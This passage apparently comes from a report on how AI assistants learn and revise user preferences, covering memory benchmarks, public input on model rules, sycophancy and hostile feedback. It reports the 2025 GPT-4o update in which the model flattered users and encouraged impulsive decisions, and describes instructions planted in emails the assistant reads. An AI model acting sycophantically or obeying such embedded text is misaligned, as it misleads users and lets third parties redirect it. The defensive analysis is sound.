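Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per round, K/T + γ m^(−k), again up to constants. If the user changes her mind every 250 rounds, K grows in proportion to T and the first term stays at 0.004. The average loss then never falls to zero, and the best one can hope for is that the process catches up quickly after each change. The second term also stays constant unless the agent asks more questions or fewer rounds are ambiguous. Liang and colleagues make it shrink by letting k grow with the logarithm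 of T, but for T = 1,000 and m = 3 that means seven questions in every ambiguous round. It is more realistic to hope that γ falls as the agent learns more about the user.

The theorem also relies on assumptions that real corrections often violate:

- A correction reveals the right action, and the agent can apply what it learned until the next change. "Not like that" reveals much less.
- The agent updates its memory immediately and without error.
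- The user answers questions truthfully, and the agent can always find a question that narrows down the possibilities evenly.

The researchers acknowledge that PAHF has no way of handling inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

Counting one error per change may also be too optimistic, because preferences often change together. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants also named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure includes any movement that large over the two weeks, whether or not the experience caused it. If a new job changes five preferences that each matter in a different task, the assistant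 may need five corrections to catch up.

### Testing adaptation to a change

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two kinds of task with simulated users. In one, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users with unusual preferences and many exceptions, such as a user who usually wants black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the other, a shopping agent chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users who accepted a product only if all of its features suited them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and could ask at most one question per task.

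The experiment had four phases:

1. Initial learning. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from feedback, going through the same tasks several times.
2. First test. The agent does new tasks for the same users without any feedback.
3. Relearning. The tasks from phase 1 return, but the users' preferences have changed. In the robot tasks, the researchers reversed the reasoning behind each preference, so a drowsy user who used to want herbal tea now wanted an energy drink. In the shopping tasks, they reshuffled the features each user liked.
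4. Second test. The agent does new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent got right in the two tests, with the reported error.

| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 27.0 ± 0.4 |
| Questions only | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 0.7 |
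| Corrections only | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.8 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 ± 1.7 | 68.8 ± 1.3 | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

(The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as results for phase 4 of the robot tasks, but in its table they belong to phase 2.)

In the robot tasks, the agent that learned only from its own questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked anything in phase 3, although it kept making mistakes. The result also held with other models and another way of storing the notes. The agent without memory improved by 12.5 points after the change, probably because an energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea. The scores before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

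The shopping results fit the explanation less well, because the agent that only asked questions scored much higher after the change than before it. The researchers don't explain this, but each product had several features, so the agent's notes may still have had gaps that led it to ask questions.

Corrections account for most of PAHF's success after a change. In the robot tasks, PAHF scored 68.8% against 68.3% for corrections alone, a difference within the reported error. Its 3.4-point lead in shopping is more convincing. Including runs with other models and storage, PAHF was ahead in all eight comparisons after the change, by 0.5 to 4.9 points, so asking before acting probably helps a little. Asking helps more clearly early on, when the agent has few corrections to learn from and a question can prevent the first mistake.

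### Remembering how a user wants an assistant to work

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemPABench, a benchmark that covers preferences about how an assistant works, whereas the preferences of Liang and colleagues' users were about what the agent brought or bought. MemPABench includes 14 preferences, such as how long the assistant's answers are, whether it explains its reasoning, whether it may act without approval and how it asks for missing information. Each preference has two or three possible settings, and a user can want one setting at work and another in personal life, so there are 28 settings per user. Choosing at random would get 45.2% of them right.

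The researchers modelled four simulated users on characters from two American television comedies and removed identifying details, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about the characters. Each user worked with the assistant in 99 sessions spread over a simulated four months. In 94 of these, the user showed a preference only by reacting to what the assistant did. For example, when the assistant sent a text without asking, one user objected that she had to see anything addressed to someone else before it went out. Human readers could identify the preference from the conversation in 99.3% of a sample of sessions.

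The other five sessions each changed one preference, following a script in which the assistant's old behaviour caused a problem and the user then stated the new rule outright. In one, the assistant dealt with three errands in a single reply and didn't book a cheap flight, so the user told it to work on one item at a time.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared four memory systems:

- File memory has a model condense older conversation into a text file, which the assistant reads in full. It is the closest of the four to a written rule set.
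- Simple RAG stores the raw messages and retrieves those most similar to the user's current message.
- Mem0 has a model extract short memories from the conversation and searches those.
- MemOS also stores memories as text and searches them, with different software.

At the end, the assistant got a new task for each of the 28 settings and had to choose a setting for it. "Selection" is the share it chose correctly, averaged over the four users for each model. "Context" is how often the assistant got both settings right in the 18 cases where a user wanted different ones at work and in personal life. "Change" is the share of the 20 changed settings that the assistant got right both before and after the change. All figures in the table are percentages.

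| Measure | Memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | None | 47.3 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| Selection | Simple RAG | 45.8 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 52.1 | 49.9 |
| Selection | Mem0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| Selection | MemOS | 46.7 | 53.3 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Selection | File | 58.0 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
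| Context | None | 27.8 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 21.8 |
| Context | Simple RAG | 14.8 | 29.6 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Context | Mem0 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Context | MemOS | 20.4 | 24.1 | 22.2 | 13.0 | 19.9 |
| Context | File | 14.8 | 13.0 | 22.2 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Change | None | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Change | Simple RAG | 20.0 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| Change | Mem0 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
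| Change | MemOS | 13.3 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Change | File | 21.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 25.4 |

Only file memory clearly improved selection, by 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6). It also improved the change score by 14.2 points (4.2 to 25.8). But compared with random guessing, no system did well on context, and file memory was only slightly better on change. Independent random guesses would get both answers right 25% of the time for a preference with two settings and 11% of the time for one with three.

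A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the three models with a listed score on a general capability index, but it chose the fewest settings correctly on average across the four memory systems.

### Why the memory systems fell short

The three systems that search their memories failed mainly because they searched for text similar to the user's current message. A request to book a room resembles earlier bookings, not an earlier complaint that the assistant asks too many questions. For a sample of assistants, two AI readers judged whether the information each assistant had before choosing a setting included a preference that applied. They found that it did in 7 of 334 cases for the three search systems, compared with 60 of 111 for file memory.

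In the two cases traced in detail, Simple RAG, Mem0 and MemOS had all stored the user's preference but failed to retrieve it. In one case, the user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. When the question of unprompted contact came up again, Simple RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS retrieved only records of events. With all three systems, the assistant chose to contact the user. With file memory, it saw the objection and chose correctly.

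The same weakness can hide a change in preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user who ate all kinds of meat and then gave up pork. A search of her history returned old orders for pork hotpot but not the change, while a memory that the agent maintained itself recorded that she no longer ate pork. This is a good reason for teams that revise rules to keep the rules separate from records of past tasks, and to select rules by the decision the assistant faces.

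File memory kept the preferences but often didn't preserve the contexts they applied to. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time, and the file recorded this as part of a general procedure. When she later corrected the assistant at work, where she wanted everything organised in a single reply, the file recorded only an exception for closely related items. Three of the four models then handled one task at a time at work in every repetition of the test. Across all cases where a user's preferences differed between the two contexts, the assistant applied one context's preference in the other 26.9% of the time with file memory and 6.0% of the time without memory.

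The system overgeneralises here because of how it writes its summaries. A note such as "In personal tasks, handle one item at a time" would have preserved the instruction's scope. The better change score and the worse context score may have the same cause, since an assistant that applies its latest instruction everywhere will keep up with changes but also apply them in situations where they don't belong.

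When the researchers gave the models the correct setting and its definition instead of a memory, the models chose correctly 99.0% of the time (99.5% on context and 98.3% on change). This shows that the main obstacle to choosing a setting was getting the right preference to the model. However, each test supplied only the relevant preference, which is easier than having to find it in a list of 28.

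The models sometimes chose the right setting but did not follow it. Five settings were especially hard to follow: leaving out the reasoning, giving short answers, recommending a single option, and two ways of asking for missing information. When the models had correct information about which setting to use and chose it, a judge model gave at least four points out of five to only 60% of the results for these five settings, compared with 95% for the others. In one case, an assistant chose to leave out its reasoning and then wrote a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

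MemPABench has only four users and 20 changes, so its averages could differ with other users. Gemini 3.8 Flash played all the users and judged the replies, although a second judge from another company largely agreed.

### Explicit corrections and reactions

The two studies differ in how much the user says, but also in several other respects.

| | PAHF | MemPABench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | What to fetch, where to put it, what to buy | How the assistant should work |
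| Feedback on an ordinary mistake | The user names the right item or the unsuitable feature | The user reacts without naming the setting |
| How the assistant learns of a change | It makes a mistake and the user corrects it | The user states the new rule after a scripted problem |
| Extent of the change | All preferences at once | Five of 28 settings, one at a time |
| Best score | 68.8% (robot) and 70.3% (shopping) after the change | 25.4% right both before and after |

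The scores in the last row measure different things. If PAHF's results before and after the change were independent, it would be right both times in about 49% of robot tasks (0.705 × 0.688) and 29% of shopping tasks (0.413 × 0.703). The shopping figure is close to file memory's 25.4%, although the two tests also differ in how easy it is to guess correctly.

PAHF also searches its notes by similarity, the method that failed in MemPABench. The search probably worked better in PAHF because a request for a favourite drink resembles a note about drinks. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much explicit corrections contributed. The change score in MemPABench can't show this either, because an assistant could fail by missing the original preference, which it had to learn from reactions, or the new rule, which the user stated in words.

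*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) isolates the effect better, showing that even capable models followed preferences less well when users expressed them more indirectly. The benchmark by Li, Paranjape and colleagues goes further by including preference changes that users at first only hint at. For example, a simulated user likes philosophical discussions in the style of Socrates, then mentions that she has become a chief executive. She now wants direct advice, but doesn't say so at the time.

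The researchers gave 25 models 4,245 questions with five possible answers, based on six months of conversations. The best model got 52.8% right. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Giving two of the newest models only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. They therefore had difficulty working out what an event meant for the preference, which better search would not solve.

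An assistant can't reasonably be expected to infer on its own whether a user's preferences have changed. In the study of real people, fewer than 20% of new experiences were followed by the kind of change the researchers counted. An assistant that rewrote its rules whenever a user mentioned a new job would often discard rules the user still wanted. It would do better to treat such news as a reason to ask, for example, "Should status emails stay at three sentences now that you have a new director?" This also prompts the assistant to ask when it otherwise wouldn't because it already has a stored rule.

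Some preferences end and nothing replaces them. A user who is planning a cruise wants help with cruises only until she has booked one. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on about a million records of real online activity, found that 77% of the patterns it traced were interests that people kept returning to, so most rules don't need an expiry date. However, models often built answers around interests that had ended, including cruise planning, so a rule tied to a temporary project should end when the project does.

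Newer memory designs try to record changes explicitly. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record alongside ordinary facts, so a search that finds an old preference can also find its replacement. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores revisable beliefs about the user and gives the agent only those that matter for the current request. It reports that, in tasks with tools, the agent used preferences more consistently this way than when it received the full history. A written rule set can similarly record when the user last confirmed each rule and which rule it replaced.

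### Evidence from real users

A limited search found no trial from 2026 in which real people corrected an assistant over weeks or months as their preferences changed. Among the closest studies, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed real people for 13 weeks, but those people rated their preferences and did not use an assistant. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), real users worked with an assistant over three sessions, and the versions with memory got better at following their preferences than the version without. Three sessions can show that an assistant learns a preference, but they give the preference little chance to change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used memories from participants' own ChatGPT conversations, but it tested single replies outside normal use and did not capture longer-term changes.

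Without such a trial, it is hard to know how well PAHF's guarantee would hold in practice. The guarantee requires the user to correct an outdated rule the first time it fails. Simulated users do this reliably, but real users may not.

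## Feedback from many people: disagreement, flattery and bad faith

When many people share a set of rules, a correction from one can lead to a complaint from another. The user who wants three-sentence emails can have them without bothering anyone, as long as the rule stays in her own memory file. If the company that runs the assistant adds her rule to the prompt all its customers share, it has to decide whose feedback counts. Some of that feedback may be mistaken or dishonest.

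### Sixty users against forty

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, who each ask it one question a day. Sixty want shorter answers and 40 want longer ones. A user who wants a short answer but gets a long one loses a minute reading it. A user who wants a long answer but gets a short one loses three minutes, because she has to ask a follow-up question. The team that owns the assistant has four main choices:

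- Separate rules. Each user's preference goes into her own memory file.
- A shared rule with an exception, such as "Keep answers short, but explain more to beginners." Suppose that 30 of the 40 who want long answers are beginners, and so are 5 of the other 60.
- A vote, which the 60 win.
- A decision by the rule's owner. Here the owner chooses long answers because they waste less time overall.

| Choice | Who gets the wrong length | Minutes lost per day | Other costs |
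|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | Nobody, once the assistant knows each preference | 0 | Users who dislike the starting length must each correct it, and the team has 100 rule sets to look after |
| Exception for beginners | 10 who want long answers, 5 who want short ones | 35 | The assistant has to recognise beginners |
| Vote for short answers | 40 who want long answers | 120 | The same 40 people lose every day |
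| Owner chooses long answers | 60 who want short answers | 60 | The owner overrules the majority |

The vote wastes twice as much time as the owner's choice because it counts everyone equally, however much time each person loses. However, a real owner rarely knows these figures and may have other motives, such as avoiding the higher cost of generating long answers. A medium length doesn't solve the problem either. If everyone loses half as much time as they would with the wrong length, users lose 90 minutes a day in total and nobody gets the length they wanted.

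Separate rules are the best choice for answer length, because each user reads only her own answers. They don't work for a help page that all 100 people read, or for a preference that could harm someone else.

Complaints don't show what most users want, because satisfied users have little reason to write. Suppose 60 of 100 users like the current rule, which keeps answers short, and 40 want longer answers. If only those 40 write in, all the feedback will favor longer answers. To find out what users as a whole want, the team has to ask a random sample.

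Changing the rule after every complaint is worse still. If users ask questions in random order and everyone who gets the wrong length complains, the rule for short answers is in force 60% of the time. The share of answers with the wrong length is then

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48,

compared with 0.40 if the team had kept the short rule and ignored everyone.

Voting on rules one at a time can also produce a combination that few people want. Suppose 60 of 100 users want short answers and 40 want long ones. All 40 who want long answers also want sources, as do 20 of those who want short ones. "Keep answers short" and "Always give sources" each win by 60 votes to 40, but only 20 users wanted both.

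### Looking for rules that most people accept

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried asking the public in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They used Polis, a program that sorts participants into groups that vote alike. Polis can rank statements by "group-aware consensus", which for two groups is

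(share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

In the example, "Keep answers short" would score 1 × 0 = 0 if the two groups voted according to their preferences. 90% of one group and 80% of the other might approve of "Answer the question in the first sentence", which would then score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The measure finds rules that both groups can accept, but it doesn't settle the dispute about length.

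The researchers left out statements that divided the groups and trained a small model on the rest. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, but most of the public's list was used only in the experiment.

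### Unclear wording or real disagreement

People can disagree about an output because they want different things or because the rule is unclear. OpenAI built a procedure for the second problem in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). It concerned content policies, the rules that determine what people may post or ask for on a service:

1. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples according to it.
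2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask the model to explain its labels.
4. They clarify the wording and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

For example, a policy might ban "instructions for getting into a locked car". The experts allow a question from someone who has locked her keys in her own car, but the model marks it as a violation. The disagreement shows the experts that they had assumed the ban didn't cover a person's own car but never wrote that down.

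In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a developer's own policy each time they classify something. A developer can therefore reword the policy and test it again without retraining the models.

The loop works because the experts own the policy, so their labels define the right answer. (The ambiguity tests by He et al. compare readers only with each other.) If members of the public supply the labels, they may understand the rule and still reject it. Better wording won't resolve that disagreement, so someone has to decide whether to change the rule.

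### Public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI faced both kinds of disagreement when it compared its Model Spec with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each one, and explained the ranking. The researchers had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions. Participants didn't read the Model Spec or have to judge abstract principles, but someone has to work out which rule a ranking supports or contradicts.

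OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the document. The ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text. OpenAI also acknowledges that another model might interpret the same text differently.

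The researchers turned the largest gaps into proposed changes in two ways:

- Automated. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the text. The ranking model then applied each new text, and the researchers kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- Human-first. A researcher read the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A model then checked whether people's written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

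The automated method can handle far more feedback, but it missed some things. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not make that inference. Neither method showed participants the final proposals and asked whether that was what they meant, which would have been the most direct check.

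OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the Model Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It was less likely to adopt a change of principle if the affected rule had more authority. The outcomes below come from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same outcomes.

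| Subject | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted: the text now allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics | The old wording left this unclear |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, although many participants wanted more of it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
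| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although many participants supported it | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first |

The new text appeared on 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made several other improvements based on public input that day.

The survey therefore changed wording more easily than policy. A reasonable argument for this is that participants judged single responses, and someone who likes a persuasive message written for her has no reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending out a million of them. But OpenAI decided which risks outweighed the participants' wishes, so it took public opinion into account without being bound by it.

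The project also did little to address the case of 60 users against 40. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and listed disagreement among them as a subject for future research. It suggested that there might one day be several sets of defaults for people with different values.

### Who has the final say

OpenAI has since removed most of the detailed guidance on style from its shared rules, in a revision of 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI argued that the model should adapt its style to each user, using her feedback and context as the evidence of what she prefers. In the example, the 60 would get short answers and the 40 long ones.

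Someone still has to decide what counts as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that the revision also removed or reduced passages on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not regard as matters of style. If OpenAI classifies a value as a style, it lets individual users set that value without having to defend this as a change of principle.

Anthropic has given the public less of a formal role in its recent revisions. It published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company replaced it partly because Claude had trouble applying the guidelines to situations they didn't cover. Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) how a version of the new text reached the public by accident in late 2025, when a user named Richard Weiss got Claude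 Opus 4.5 to reproduce it. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the official version in January 2026.

Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) thank colleagues and external reviewers for their feedback on *Claude's Constitution*, and list several Claude models among the authors. According to the document, Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to make all its other guidance consistent with it, so a change to the document can affect many other rules.

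Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and warns that parts of it may later look "deeply wrong". But thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the text does not specify who has to approve a revision. He suggests that Anthropic always consult at least the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and announce publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make changes easier to follow but would give users no more say in them.

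In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes taking part of the decision away from the companies. Under his plan, 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from a pool. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, although a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

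The three months of preparation would address one weakness of OpenAI's survey, in which people judged responses without weighing the wider consequences. Choosing three constitutions would also leave some room for disagreement. But the plan would do little for someone with a specific complaint, because council members would choose between whole documents that normally stay in place for two years.

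### Feedback that rewards flattery

Even if all users agree with each other, their approval can teach a model the wrong thing. People tend to like answers that match their views, so a model that learns from their reactions may learn to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update trained the model's weights and did not revise its written rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but training pushed the model away from that rule.

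OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and two possible answers receive these invented scores:

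| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, praise gets the higher total when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w,

which is true whenever w is above one third. At a weight of 0.3, the ratings do no harm in this case. At 0.4, training favours the flattering answer.

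OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because user approval was also part of the reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it will block a release over such problems even when the figures look good.

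Written rules can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an assistant warns a user that her status email plays down a budget overrun, and she replies, "Just write what I asked for." A system might store the rule "Do not question the user's account of the project." She would then complain less, so every measure based on her reactions would show an improvement, even though her emails would be less accurate.

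She can read the rule and delete it if she notices it, but it's better to stop the system from writing it. Under the Model Spec, only an explicit request can override objectivity. Infobae reports that, under the October 2026 version, the model shouldn't infer such a request from a guess about what the user would like to hear. A system that revises rules can likewise require an explicit request before it writes any rule that would make the model less candid, so "Just write what I asked for" wouldn't be enough.

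It is less certain how much stored preferences increase sycophancy in practice. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Stored user profiles increased excessive agreement the most, by a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models, and some became more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic and unrelated to the user. This suggests that part of the increase comes from the longer context rather than the preferences themselves.

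A team can directly measure whether a user's stored rules make the model less accurate, which is a separate problem from excessive agreement. It can write questions with known answers in which the user mentions a mistaken belief, then run them with and without her rules. Suppose the model gets 170 of 200 right without the rules and 158 with them, because the rules spoil 15 answers and correct 3. If a changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The team should then remove the rules one at a time to find which are responsible.

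### Mistaken and hostile feedback

A user can't really be wrong about wanting three-sentence emails, so the assistant can take her word for it. It should check a factual claim against another source, especially if the resulting rule will reach other people. If she says that a contract ends on 30 June and the contract gives 13 June, a rule to "use 30 June" would repeat her mistake in every later email. The assistant should point out the discrepancy before storing anything.

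Some feedback is deliberately misleading. Someone who wants a shared assistant to recommend a product, ignore a warning or reveal information might present the request as an ordinary correction. A single message may look harmless, and one person may send many similar messages. No known method reliably detects bad intentions from the text alone, so it is safer to limit what any piece of feedback can change.

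The first safeguard is a record of each rule's origin, like the one Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team keeps. When many people give feedback, the record should also show which account it came from and whether the words were the user's own or from something the assistant was reading. If the assistant summarises an email containing the sentence "Always copy this address on replies", that sentence is part of the task, not a correction. The Model Spec is a little more flexible about such text. According to OpenAI's release notes, a model may sometimes give implicit authority to a tool's output if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. A stricter policy makes sense for lasting rules, because a mistake would affect every later task.

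The record also lets the team count the people requesting a change instead of their messages. But different accounts may belong to the same person, so a large number of requests should lead to a review, not an automatic update.

Limits on authority reduce the damage that a bad rule can do. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has had five levels of authority, which are, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. No user or developer can override rules at the top two levels. A rule learned from a user's feedback should have at most that user's authority, and moving it into a shared file shouldn't give it more. A user could then teach her assistant to be brief, but no amount of user feedback could teach it to skip the approval that a company requires before it deletes shared files.

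Review matters most for rules that affect other people. The reviewer should see the original message next to the proposed rule, because a harmless-looking rule may go well beyond what the user asked for. It also helps if someone other than the requester approves the rule. Reviewing every change to a personal memory file would take too long, so a team can reserve review for shared rules and any rule that affects permissions, private data or factual claims.

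Finally, a team needs a quick way to undo a change that passes review and still causes harm. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. Changing the prompt was faster, but it only reduced the flattery. In June 2025, the company also withdrew a version of o4-mini, meant to improve the length of responses, after less than a week because automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. Even a change to response length can have side effects, so monitoring has to cover more than the behaviour the team set out to change.

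Deleting a bad rule may not remove all its effects. Other rules may repeat it, a merged rule may contain part of it, and the assistant may have stored notes while following it. If each rule's record lists the earlier rules it builds on, the team can find and check these too. The team should also keep dated copies of the whole rule set, so it can return to the last good version and then restore the legitimate corrections users have made since.
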